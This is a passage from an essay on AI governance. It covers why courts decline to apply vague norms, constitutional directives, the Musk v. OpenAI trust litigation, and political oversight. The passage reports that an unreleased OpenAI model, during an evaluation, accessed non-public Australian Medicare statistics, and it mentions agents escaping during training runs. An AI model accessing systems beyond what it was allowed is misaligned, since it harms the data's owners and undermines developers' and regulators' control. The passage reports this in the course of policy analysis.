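| The norm binds, but a text keeps courts out | The deadlines for agencies in Executive Order 14409, which creates no right that anyone can enforce | A change to the text |
| The norm binds, but courts decline to apply it | The US Constitution's limits on drawing electoral districts to favour a party | A test that judges are willing to use |
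| Courts would apply the norm, but this claimant has no right to sue | A watchdog group under SB 53 | A wider right to sue, or an official who takes up the case |

The claimant loses in each case, but the norms differ in legal status. A company that ignores the accord has broken no law. An official who misses a deadline in the executive order has disobeyed the president, who can discipline them even though no outsider can sue. If California's attorney general took up the watchdog group's complaint, a court would hear it in the usual way.

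A statute may limit who can sue, as SB 53 does, or the courts' general rules may. In US federal courts, claimants need standing: they must show that the defendant caused them a concrete injury that the court can remedy. Someone who is merely worried about AI usually can't show this.

Some norms are unsuitable for courts for more than one reason. In 1989 the Senate removed a federal judge, Walter Nixon, after a committee heard the witnesses on behalf of the full Senate. Nixon argued that this was not a proper trial, but in 1993 the Supreme Court refused to decide the question. The Constitution keeps courts out by giving the Senate the "sole" power to try impeachments, and the justices also thought the word "try" gave them no test they could apply.

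### When judges decline to decide

The best-known American list of reasons for declining comes from *Baker v. Carr* (1962). Tennessee had not redrawn its legislative districts since 1901, so a vote in a growing city counted for much less than one in the countryside. The Supreme Court held that federal courts could hear the voters' complaint, but it also listed six signs that a dispute is a "political question". Fallon (2006), in *Judicially Manageable Standards and Constitutional Meaning*, quotes them in full. In plainer words, they are:

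- The Constitution gives the issue to another branch of government.
- Judges have no "discoverable and manageable standards" for resolving it.
- They could not decide it without first making a policy choice that isn't theirs to make.
- Deciding it would show a lack of respect for another branch.
- There is an unusual need to stick to a political decision already made.
- It would be embarrassing if different branches gave different answers.

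The missing standards and the prior policy choice matter most for AI, since the last three signs mainly concern relations between branches of government.

Fallon, a Harvard law professor, points out that judges usually have to create manageable standards themselves. The Constitution requires a president to be at least 35, and judges can apply that as it stands. But its guarantee of "equal protection of the laws" gives them almost no guidance on electoral districts. In 1964, without any change to that wording, the Supreme Court used the guarantee to require state legislative districts with roughly equal populations, and courts have applied this test ever since.

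The Court could not agree on a similar test for partisan gerrymandering, in which politicians draw districts to favour their own party. *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019) concerned a North Carolina map that Republicans had designed to win ten of 13 seats, and a Maryland map that Democrats had designed to take a seat from Republicans. The Court ruled by five votes to four that federal courts could not hear such claims. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that extreme gerrymanders were "incompatible with democratic principles". But judges would first have to decide what fairness meant. It could mean more competitive districts, a suitable share of safe seats for each party, or respect for traditional boundaries. They would then have to decide how much unfairness was too much. Roberts thought these were political questions that the law did not answer.

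Justice Elena Kagan disagreed, because lower courts had already found a workable test. They asked whether politicians had meant to entrench their party, and whether they had succeeded to an extreme degree. One expert used a computer to draw more than 24,000 maps of North Carolina without trying to help either party. Over 99% of them would have given Democrats at least one more seat than the real map did.

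Judges could use a similar comparison for AI. They may not know how safe a model should be, but they could ask whether a developer's safeguards were far weaker than those of every comparable company. This test would catch only the worst developers, and it would fail if the whole industry were careless, like the tug owners who did without radios.

According to Fallon, the Supreme Court looks for several qualities in a test. Judges must be able to understand it and use it to sort cases without being arbitrary. Different judges should usually reach the same result. The test should depend on facts that a court can establish, which is one reason judges avoid ruling on military operations. It also helps if judges can tell what to order when the claimant wins.

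A test can have more or less of each quality, so the Court still has to decide how much is enough. Fallon argues that it ends up asking whether hearing such cases would do more good than harm. In a 2004 gerrymandering case, Justice Antonin Scalia asked whether faster progress towards majority rule was worth the delay, uncertainty and partisan hostility that courts would face, and thought it wasn't. Fallon observes that this question is too open-ended to meet the Court's own requirement of manageability. So when judges say they can't apply a norm, they may partly mean they shouldn't, and they could change their minds if the alternatives to a lawsuit got worse.

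### If courts can judge "reasonable care"

Vague wording can't fully explain why courts decline some cases. Juries regularly decide whether a driver or a surgeon took "reasonable care", a phrase no more precise than "mitigate systemic risk". Fallon notes that judges also apply tests of "fairness" and "justice" in many areas of law.

People already agree on much of what careful driving involves, and surgeons can tell a jury what a careful surgeon does. Experts on frontier models agree on much less, so two juries might reach opposite verdicts on the same safeguard. This is a better argument for refusing AI cases than the lack of precedent, since courts have a long line of precedents on reasonable care only because they agreed to hear the early cases.

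A norm's suitability for courts also depends on the remedy sought. Fallon discusses two cases that followed the Ohio National Guard's killing of students at Kent State University in 1970. In one, the claimants asked a court to order changes in how the state organised and supervised the Guard. The Supreme Court dismissed the case as a political question in 1973, partly because judges lacked the competence to design such a remedy. In the other, the claimants sought damages, and a year later the Court found no such problem. Similarly, a court could more easily decide whether a developer owes a hospital compensation for a cyberattack than redesign the developer's training process.

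A negligence case is also fairly self-contained, because it usually concerns a few parties and something that has already happened. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), Lon Fuller explained why this helps. He compared polycentric disputes, in which settling one point shifts many others, to a spider's web, where a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the rest. One of his examples was a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums "in equal shares". Whether a museum should get a particular painting depends on which others it gets, so a judge can't simply award them one at a time. Fuller thought courts work by letting the people affected present evidence and arguments. If a decision affects many people in complicated ways, most of them will never get that chance.

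Suppose a campaign group asks a judge to delay a developer's new model by three months for more tests. The delay would reduce the model's expected harm from 10 units to 6. But a rival sees a chance to win customers and cuts its own testing, so the expected harm from its model rises from 10 units to 16. Total expected harm rises from 20 units to 22. The judge hears only from the developer and the campaign group, and may think the order has prevented 4 units of harm.

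Fuller accepted that almost every dispute is polycentric to some extent, and courts sometimes take on very complicated problems. In the *Urgenda* case of 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The judges could draw on broad scientific and diplomatic agreement about what developed countries needed to do, and they let the government choose how to do it. Less than a month later, in *Juliana v. United States*, an American appeals court dismissed a claim by young people who wanted a federal plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions. The majority thought a court had no power to design and supervise such a plan.

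A Dutch-style order on AI would need a similar minimum that experts and governments already accept. No such figure exists for how fast companies may develop AI.

### Political conventions and underenforced law

People can treat a norm as obligatory even though it isn't law. One example is the Sewel convention, under which the UK Parliament does not normally legislate on devolved matters without the consent of the devolved legislature, such as the Scottish Parliament. In *Miller* (2017), a case about Britain's departure from the European Union, the UK Supreme Court refused to enforce the convention because judges are "neither the parents nor the guardians of political conventions".

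Parliament had put the convention into the Scotland Act, but the Act only "recognised" that Parliament would "not normally" legislate without consent, and the Court treated those words as a description of political practice. The signatories of the White House accord have said it may make sense to put its steps into law. If Congress merely recognised that developers normally have robust controls, they might have no new legal duties.

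Conversely, a norm can be law even though courts don't fully enforce it. Sager (1978), in *Fair Measure*, called constitutional norms of this kind "underenforced". Courts may hold back because they can't devise a workable test or remedy, but he argued that the norm still binds officials in full. In Fallon's example, American courts uphold a prison's disciplinary punishment if "some evidence" supports it, since a judge can check that quickly from the file. An officer who punishes an inmate he knows to be innocent may pass this test, but he has still denied the inmate due process.

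Political bodies can therefore hold themselves to a stricter reading of the Constitution than judges would impose. *Courting Disaster* (Sager, 2005) gives the example of President Andrew Jackson, who vetoed a new charter for the national bank in 1832 because he thought it unconstitutional. The Supreme Court had already upheld the bank, but its ruling didn't oblige him to keep the bank going. In *The Constitution Outside the Courts*, Flemming (2000) accepts underenforcement only where political processes are generally trustworthy, and wants courts to step in elsewhere.

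These writers were discussing governments, and their argument is less reassuring when applied to companies. Officials swear to uphold the Constitution, while a developer's lawyers may treat anything a court won't punish as permitted. Sager's distinction is still useful, though, because a developer may fall short of its EU duty to mitigate systemic risks even if no judge would find a breach.

### Sorting five AI norms

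| Norm | Does it bind? | Could a court apply it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report an incident by a deadline | Yes, for example in California | Easily | Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty |
| Mitigate systemic risk | Yes, in the EU | Yes, mainly by reviewing the Commission's decisions | Experts disagree about what is adequate |
| Adopt "robust" controls under the White House accord | No | Probably, if a law required them | It is only a pledge |
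| Develop AI for the benefit of humanity | Yes, for a charity with that purpose | Partly | Few people can sue, and judges can't easily measure the benefit |
| Slow development when risks outrun safeguards | Not as a general duty | Probably not, in those words | It requires policy choices and affects the whole industry |

A judge needs a date and a definition of "incident" to decide whether a company reported one late. The definition can be difficult, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed, but courts routinely interpret definitions.

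The duty to mitigate systemic risk is much vaguer. However, EU judges review a decision the Commission has already made, so they don't have to work out from scratch how safe a model should be.

If Congress required robust controls and an external audit, a judge could look at what problems the auditor found and whether the company fixed them, so the word "robust" isn't what keeps the accord's promise out of court.

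### OpenAI's charitable mission

A company's mission statement usually binds nobody, but a charity must use its assets for its stated purpose. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the public's benefit. Elon Musk gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. The following year OpenAI created a for-profit arm, to which it moved its employees and nearly all its intellectual property. Musk sued in August 2024, claiming that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI had broken its terms.

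In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before the trial. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she thought it was a "toss-up" whether a trust existed. But Fortune (2025) reports that she indicated she would be inclined to stop the business from escaping the nonprofit's control if a trust did exist. She regarded the dispute as suitable for a court.

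OpenAI then argued that Musk had no right to sue and that his gifts had no specific charitable purpose. Judge Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* let the case continue. Until 1964, she explained, only California's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust. The state's highest court then allowed other people with a special interest to sue, partly because relying on the attorney general alone was difficult in practice. She held that a donor like Musk had such an interest.

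She also held that a charitable purpose can be broad. A gift to a hospital "to support medical research" can create a trust, even though research is already part of what the hospital does. But Musk relied on narrower conditions. He said he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source. A court can establish whether an organisation has done these things. Deciding whether ChatGPT has benefited humanity would be much harder, because a judge would have to weigh faster medical research, for example, against lost jobs and the risk of accidents.

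The trial of Musk's claims against OpenAI did not settle whether it had broken a charitable trust. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI's lawyer Bill Savitt said the facts showed it was a "mission-driven organization", but Daily Journal notes that jurors never reached the allegation that it had abandoned its mission.

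Musk said he would appeal. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reported an appeal under way that summer, but it was by his company xAI in a separate case about trade secrets. SFist (2026) reported that an antitrust part of the original lawsuit was unresolved in May.

*Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a commentary from the University of Western Australia, argues that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. Musk had the money and the right to sue, but he missed a three-year deadline. California's attorney general has ten years to enforce a charitable trust.

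The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California had already obtained more than Musk did, without a trial. OpenAI had proposed to remove the nonprofit's control over the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, spent more than a year reviewing its plans. In October 2025 she announced that she did not object to a revised version, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the nonprofit kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, and that its safety committee can stop the release of a new product. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, set out his own agreement with OpenAI in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

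These conditions are much easier to enforce than a duty to benefit humanity. A judge could decide whether OpenAI had released a model that the committee had blocked, and wouldn't have to decide whether the model was good for the world. But the committee also has to be willing to block one. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The Philadelphia Inquirer adds that only two of the nonprofit's board members have to be people who aren't also on the company's board, so the others could be supervising themselves.

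Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on whether OpenAI follows its charitable mission, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain. But when he sued the company in November 2026, he relied on unfair competition and public nuisance law. Those laws let him focus on the Hugging Face intrusion and the company's conduct around it, which are easier to prove than a failure to benefit humanity.

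### A duty to slow down

The frontier AI laws in the EU, California and New York impose no general duty to slow development when risks outrun safeguards. If a legislature enacted one in those words, judges would have good reasons to decline to apply it. No common scale exists for comparing risks with safeguards. A judge would have to decide how much risk the public should accept, which is the kind of prior policy choice that *Baker* warned about. The judge would then have to predict how rivals would respond to a delay, and might have to supervise the delay for months while the developer's models and tests kept changing.

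A legislature could give courts a narrower question. For example, it could require a developer to stop a training run as soon as it discovers that an agent has escaped, and to get a regulator's approval before restarting. A judge could use the developer's records to decide whether it had complied. An official could still make the harder judgment about how dangerous the model is, as one would under the FRONTIER Act.

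## Who enforces a norm that courts will not?

If a legislature required AI developers to slow down when risks exceed safeguards, and judges declined to apply the duty, only politicians could enforce it. Many countries have roughly similar duties in their constitutions, mostly on subjects like schooling, health and inequality. Their experience is some of the best evidence on whether a binding duty achieves anything when courts do not enforce it.

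### Constitutional directives

A constitutional directive is a duty in a constitution to pursue some aim. It is addressed mainly to political bodies, and courts do not directly enforce it. Khaitan (2019), in *Constitutional Directives*, counts about 36 constitutions that contain directives, starting with Ireland's in 1937. The count includes successive constitutions from a few countries, including three from Nepal. All of them have directives on basic needs such as health care or education, and about 15 also tell the state to redistribute income and wealth. Weis (2017), in *Constitutional directive principles*, describes these duties as binding but meant to take effect mainly through legislation.

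Khaitan finds two duties in each directive. The first, which applies immediately, is to try to reach the aim. The second is to reach it fully by some later date, which the constitution may or may not specify. Nigeria's government, for example, must "strive to eradicate illiteracy". If it closed schools and did nothing else, it would breach the first duty, even though the second has no deadline. The directive sets the aim and requires governments to act on it, but lets later governments decide how and when. This makes it easier for people who disagree to adopt a constitution, because the losers can hope to win later in ordinary politics.

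Nobody can sue the state merely for neglecting a directive. Weis thinks a provision's structure determines whether it is a directive or an enforceable right, but Khaitan thinks it depends on how a country's lawyers and judges treat the provision. For example, South Africa's constitution lists environmental protection among its fundamental rights, yet the courts have so far treated part of the environmental clause as a directive. They could start enforcing that part without a change to the text.

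In India, politicians and courts both help carry out the constitution's directives. Under Article 37, no court may enforce the directives, but they are "fundamental in the governance of the country" and the state must apply them when it makes laws. Judges are still more willing to accept a limit on a right if the legislature imposed it to carry out a directive, and when a statute has two possible meanings, they have often chosen the one that furthers a directive. In 1993 the Supreme Court relied on the education directive when it held that the right to life included primary schooling, and it gave the legislature's inaction as one reason for stepping in. A constitutional amendment later made primary education an express right.

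Legal aid has gone less well. A directive added in 1976 calls for the state to provide it, and *The Emerging Civil Right to Counsel in India* (Zasloff, 2023) describes how Indian courts soon used the directive to help establish a right to a lawyer in criminal cases. For civil cases, such as disputes over land or child custody, people had to wait for Parliament, which passed a statute in 1987 but made the funding depend on annual budgets. The national legal aid authority received 1.5 billion rupees in 2018–19, or about one rupee per Indian. The budget then fell to 1.4 billion, and the law ministry later asked for only 1 billion. Legislators had passed the law the directive called for but had not paid for much of what it required. Zasloff argues that the courts are part of "the State" that the directive addresses, so they could pay for lawyers themselves, but he knows of nobody who had suggested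 this before.

### Did directives change what politicians did?

Khaitan found at least 131 Indian statutes that explicitly cite the directives. Parties cite them too. In its 1989 manifesto, the Bharatiya Janata Party, then in opposition, accused the government of forgetting them. This is good evidence that politicians find the directives useful in an argument, but they might have passed many of the same statutes anyway. They also have a legal reason to cite a directive, since judges may then review the statute more leniently. So even in India, political enforcement of the directives depends partly on courts.

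Irish politicians have mostly ignored their directives. In *Directive Principles, Political Constitutionalism, and Constitutional Culture*, Kenny and Musgrove McCann (2022) searched more than 80 years of debates in the lower house of parliament and counted each time a member used the directives to argue about policy. They left out debates about whether the directives were any good.

| Period | Uses in debate | Average per decade |
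|---|---|---|
| First ten years of the constitution | 30 | 30 |
| 1948–1957 | 10 | 10 |
| 1958–1997 | 20 | 5 |
| From 1998 to about 2021 | 6 | 2–3 |

In the first decade, almost all the uses of the directives came from the opposition, and ministers hardly ever cited them in reply. In 1946 one member searched the constitution for support for his amendments to a bill and seemed surprised to find the directives there. The six most recent uses cover a period that included a banking collapse, years of austerity and a housing crisis. The researchers could not detect influence that nobody mentioned, but a politician relying on the constitution would have had good reason to say so.

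Khaitan suggests that directives matter politically only if people disagree about them and the state is far from fulfilling them. On this account, Irish directives were unimportant because they reflected Catholic teaching that most politicians already accepted. But members cited them most when the Church was powerful and least after its influence had declined, which doesn't fit this account very well. Kenny and Musgrove McCann think the Irish case shows that a text can't create a political culture by itself. Part of the explanation may simply be that ministers lost nothing by ignoring arguments based on the directives, so the opposition gradually stopped making them.

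### How politicians can enforce a duty

Some later constitutions make a directive harder to ignore by requiring the government to report on it. One of Thailand's former constitutions gave new ministers 15 days to explain how they would carry out the directives. Nepal's government must report on progress every year, and a parliamentary committee monitors it. Khaitan leaves open whether legislators will take these reports as seriously as a budget or treat them as a formality.

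A court may be able to enforce a duty to report on a goal even if it would hesitate to enforce the goal itself. In 2022 the English High Court ruled that the UK government's plan for reaching net zero emissions was too vague for Parliament to judge whether it would work. The judge ordered ministers to write a better explanation but did not tell them how to cut emissions.

At a committee hearing, legislators can ask follow-up questions about what a written report leaves out. Hearings work best when legislators already have documents to check the answers against, and getting those documents usually requires the power to demand them. In the US Congress, the majority party largely controls that power, so a committee may have little interest in using it to embarrass a president of the majority's own party.

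Legislators can also refuse to fund a program or confirm an official. These powers are stronger because the government can't just promise to do better and carry on. But they can backfire. If a regulator inspects too few AI companies, for example, cutting its budget will probably reduce inspections further.

An independent watchdog can supply some of the expertise that politicians lack. Britain's Climate Change Committee measures the country's progress on emissions every year, and the government has to respond to its findings in Parliament. Opposition politicians can then quote its numbers instead of producing their own. But ministers appoint the committee's members and fund it, so they could weaken it without abolishing it.

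Voters can remove a government, but they judge everything it has done at once. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from November 2026 in which more than half of American voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The winners therefore have a reason to do something about AI, but they can't tell from that result whether those voters were worried about electricity bills or biological weapons.

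### Why would anyone in power comply?

All of these methods rely on powerful people respecting rules they might be able to ignore or repeal. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, calls this the puzzle of constitutional commitment. Lawyers usually answer that courts make governments comply, but Levinson thinks this leaves unexplained why a popular president obeys judges, who have no army.

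The same problem arises with ordinary statutes. In 2010 the UK Parliament required ministers to meet targets for reducing child poverty by 2020. A different majority abolished the targets in 2016.

James Madison, one of the main designers of the US Constitution, doubted that written limits would restrain a determined majority. He proposed giving power to people whose own interests would lead them to protect constitutional values. A senator who enjoys questioning officials, for instance, will defend the Senate's right to do it. Levinson points out that this works only if the institutions survive, and that Madison never explained why a majority that would ignore a ban on some policy would leave the Senate alone.

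One common answer is that today's majority follows the norm because it expects to be in opposition later. Suppose a government would gain 6 units by refusing to answer the opposition's questions, but the other party would then do the same when it took power. A party loses 4 units for each term it spends in opposition without answers. If the government expects to lose two of the next four elections, its loss from refusing would be 8 units, so it should answer. If it expects to lose only one, the loss would be 4 units, so it may as well refuse. Political enforcement is therefore weakest against a party that doesn't expect to lose elections.

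People who build careers and plans around an institution also defend it, because they have something to lose if it disappears. Levinson thinks forces like these protect institutions and procedures better than they protect particular policies. Britain's child poverty law fits this pattern. Parliament abolished the targets, but after resistance in the House of Lords the government had to keep publishing figures on children in low-income households. A legislature that wants to control AI risk for decades should therefore probably put more effort into a permanent committee with its own staff and powers than into a declaration that AI must be safe.

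The argument about taking turns applies to political parties but not to AI companies, since OpenAI will never swap places with the legislators who question it. A company may instead cooperate because it wants to sell to the government, avoid a stricter law, or keep its customers' trust.

### The Medicare hearing

In Australia, legislators questioned OpenAI before any court had considered the company's conduct. On 18 June 2026, during an evaluation, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI learnt of this in August while reviewing old incidents after the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. OpenAI said the model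 had not accessed any personal health records.

A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. Kwon said staff had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. That was probably the most useful admission of the day, because it meant Australia had been relying on OpenAI to report itself.

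Kwon said OpenAI would now notify the owner of an affected system immediately, even if it didn't yet know what had happened, and was checking its tests as far back as November 2025. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet. OpenAI had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

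Most of this can't have resulted from the hearing itself. OpenAI sent the New South Wales warning the week before and had already apologised in a blog post. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had made the Medicare breach public in late September, and OpenAI could expect hard questions in October, which gave it good reason to fix what it could first. The prospect of the hearing may therefore have contributed, but so may the bad publicity in Australia and the trouble OpenAI was already in at home.

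The hearing put OpenAI's promises on the public record. If the company takes 12 weeks to report another breach, the committee can quote Kwon. Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such incidents, which would make it awkward for the company to lobby against a reporting law. The government was already considering whether to introduce one and whether the breach had broken any existing law.

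But the 12 committee members could not independently check what Kwon told them. OpenAI said it was using about 7,000 specialised chips and spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for other incidents, and only OpenAI could see the results. Anthropic told the same committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia, a claim the members could not check either.

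Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported on emails and texts that showed delays in the government's response and worries in Canberra. Public servants may be just as reluctant as companies to publicise a failure, so a committee needs documents from both.

### What the new US Congress plans to do

Democrats have promised many investigations after they take control of Congress in January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that the topics include how AI companies disclose safety incidents and how federal agencies use AI for surveillance. Control of Congress will let Democratic committee chairs use subpoenas to demand testimony or documents, giving them a chance to obtain the internal records that the Australian committee lacked.

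Some Democrats want a special committee on AI to do the work, but incoming chairs of existing committees have lobbied against one to protect their own areas. Madison's idea was that legislators who guard their powers will defend an institution against the president. The same motive will also lead them to defend it against a new institution that might do the job better.

More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They plan to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions, using their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out why. They may hear about an incident sooner than a committee would, but a caucus is an informal group that can't issue subpoenas, so they will depend on people choosing to talk to them.

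None of these plans had produced results by early December, but there is a small sign that companies act when they expect questions. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, faced hearings early that month about sales to China. Before they began, it announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to verify where its chips were. Congress was also considering stricter export laws, which may have worried Nvidia more than the hearings did.

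### Principles without penalties in Britain and Japan

The UK has relied on regulators to apply norms that courts can't enforce. In March 2023 the government published five principles for AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge harmful decisions. It asked existing regulators to apply them within their own fields, but didn't put them into law. The medicines regulator, for example, would consider medical AI, and the financial regulator would consider AI in banks. Ministers said they might later require regulators to take the principles into account, but they never introduced that duty.

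The most visible result is a set of regulators' plans for AI. In February 2024 ministers asked the main regulators to publish these by the end of April, and many did. The plans made it easier to see what each regulator thought it was responsible for, but they couldn't fill the largest gap, which is that none of these regulators has the job of supervising a frontier developer before it releases a model. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but developers give it access voluntarily. Ministers promised in July 2024 to seek binding requirements for the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill two years later.

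Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 is a law, but it looks rather like a directive because it puts most of its duties on the government. The government had to adopt a national plan and create a headquarters for AI policy, led by the prime minister and including the whole cabinet. It must also study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and can then give businesses guidance and advice. Companies that develop or use AI have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures, but the act contains no penalty for refusing.

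The government did what the act required of it fairly quickly. The headquarters was working by September 2025, and the cabinet approved the first plan that December. Evidence that the act changed what any frontier developer did is much harder to find.

In January 2026, Britain and Japan both had to respond when people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent and post them on X. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. Within days, X announced restrictions on such images. Japanese officials also asked X for improvements, and a minister said they would consider every option if X didn't make them, but X had already announced its restrictions by then.

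Many governments were complaining about Grok at once, so nobody can say which of them persuaded X. But when Britain's regulator, Ofcom, needed to act, it used a statute with large fines rather than the five principles. The principles might have helped officials notice the problem or explain why it mattered, but they gave Ofcom no power over X.

### The US–China dialogue

No court or regulator can enforce a promise between the United States and China. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the US announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for discussing AI incidents, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. China calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue simply an AI dialogue.

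The two governments announced a channel for talking to each other, which can be useful even though it does not limit what their developers may build. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link. It removed no missiles, but it was meant to reduce the chance that one side would misread the other in an emergency. An AI channel could similarly help if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and officials in Beijing had to decide whether it was an attack.

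These two governments can respond to each other in kind, which a company and a parliament cannot. Each may expect to need a quick, honest answer one day, which gives it a reason to provide one now. The first real test will be whether either government uses the channel to report an incident the other hasn't already discovered.

### Should Congress approve the government's own AI?

Governments are also major users of AI, and it is especially hard to make an executive branch enforce rules against itself. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over being labelled a "supply-chain risk" is an example. On 26 March 2026, before the rulings of August and September, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, granted the company a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues.

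The judges in the dispute had to decide whether the government could lawfully treat a supplier this way, not whether AI should control lethal weapons or analyse data on millions of Americans. Congress could settle those questions for every supplier. A company can try to settle them through its contracts, as Anthropic did, but the government can then look for a supplier with fewer objections.

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that because the Senate already has to confirm the people who run departments, Congress should also examine AI systems that could largely replace the staff below them. Presidents depend on human staff, including soldiers and civil servants, who have their own values, can go to prison for breaking the law, and sometimes refuse an order. An AI system might do the work of a whole department and never refuse.

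The approval process would have five steps:

1. Congress lists the government activities where AI could most threaten people's liberty. LawAI suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military inside the country.
2. A statute bans AI from those activities by default. Congress exempts testing, as well as narrow systems that are unlikely to replace many officials.
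3. The president sends Congress a detailed proposal for a particular system, including its test results, its safeguards, who may use it and for what.
4. The two sides negotiate, and Congress may add conditions such as regular reports or an expiry date.
5. Congress passes an ordinary law permitting that system. The ban stays in place for all others.

Suppose the Justice Department wants a system that combines tax records, camera footage and purchased data to find unreported crimes. The system could catch many criminals, but an official could also use it against the president's opponents and ignore the president's friends. Congress might approve the system on condition that an inspector can see every search. Because Congress would be looking at one real system, it wouldn't have to foresee every abuse in a general statute. LawAI compares this to a confirmation hearing, where senators judge a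 nominee's character without first defining good character in law.

One objection is that Congress is slow, divided and short of technical knowledge. LawAI accepts much of this and proposes a new congressional office for AI, with separate staff for each party and some shared experts. More staff would give Congress more technical knowledge but would not make it less divided. Since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, 41 senators could block a system that would do a lot of good.

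LawAI's default ban would change who benefits from deadlock. At present, the executive can often go ahead if Congress can't agree on a rule. Under the ban, the executive would have to wait, and a president who wanted a system badly enough would have to offer safeguards the opposition could accept. This is close to Madison's approach, because it gives a veto to people with a political interest in preventing abuse.

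The plan's penalties are weaker than they look. Federal employees who deliberately broke the ban, and companies that deliberately helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. LawAI models these on the Antideficiency Act, which makes it a crime for officials to knowingly spend money that Congress hasn't provided. Apparently nobody has ever been convicted under that act. Prosecutors work for the president, who may have wanted the spending, just as a president may want a banned AI system.

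Companies might take the threat more seriously because prosecutors usually have five years to bring federal charges. That is longer than a presidential term, so a supplier would have to worry about the next administration as well as the current one. A presidential pardon could remove the criminal risk but not necessarily the civil penalties.

LawAI's suggested list would cover only part of the Anthropic dispute. Mass surveillance of Americans would probably count as domestic intelligence, so the Pentagon would need a congressional vote before using any company's model for it. Fully autonomous weapons abroad are not on the list. Unless Congress added them, the government could keep using them without a vote, and a supplier's refusal might again be the main obstacle.

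## Should the most expert body enforce each norm?

Under LawAI's plan, members of Congress would vote on AI systems that few of them could explain. Many people would rather leave such decisions to experts, and the reasoning behind that preference has three premises:

1. Enforcing a norm well takes knowledge of what the norm turns on.
2. Some bodies have more of this knowledge than others.
3. No other difference between the bodies matters more.

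If all three premises are true, the most expert body should enforce each norm. But the people who know most about a frontier model nearly always work for its developer, so the argument would have OpenAI, for example, enforce norms against itself, which hardly anyone wants. A defender could limit the argument to bodies independent of the developer, but this gives up the third premise, because independence would then matter more than expertise.

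The argument still has some force, since a body that doesn't understand AI models will probably enforce norms on them badly. It is harder to decide how much weight expertise should get and whether one body has to enforce a whole norm.

### Legislatures, agencies and courts compared

The American law professor Neil Komesar argued in *In Search of a General Approach to Legal Analysis* that every legal decision involves a choice among imperfect institutions, and he applied the same method to constitutional law in 1984. By this reasoning, a critic who objects that judges know little about AI also has to show that another body would do the job better. An agency's staff may know little more than the judges, or may know more but be too close to the companies.

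In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Scherer (2016) compared the main bodies that could regulate AI, when hardly any law dealt with the subject. The table combines his comparison with some general points about American institutions.

| | Legislature | Agency | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Generalists who learn from hearings and lobbyists | Can hire specialists, if it can attract them | Generalists who hear experts chosen by each side |
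| **Access to information** | Hearings, sometimes with the power to demand documents | Can investigate on its own initiative | Can make the parties hand over documents, but only in a case that somebody has brought |
| **Speed** | Can act before harm, but passes laws slowly | Can act before harm, but may take years to make a rule | Usually waits for harm, and a case can take years |
| **Independence** | Members need votes, donations and their party's support | Depends on who can dismiss its leaders | Strong, since federal judges serve for life |
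| **Legitimacy** | Strongest, because voters choose the members | Indirect, through the law that created it | Comes from applying law fairly, not from elections |
| **Remedies** | Can change the law, withhold money or create an agency | Guidance, and often orders or penalties | Compensation, penalties and orders against the parties |

Legislators have little time to become experts. Scherer notes that after the 2012 elections, the Democratic Party's House campaign committee advised new members to spend four to five hours a day calling donors and other supporters. This was about twice the time party leaders expected them to spend on committee hearings and votes, or on meetings with constituents.

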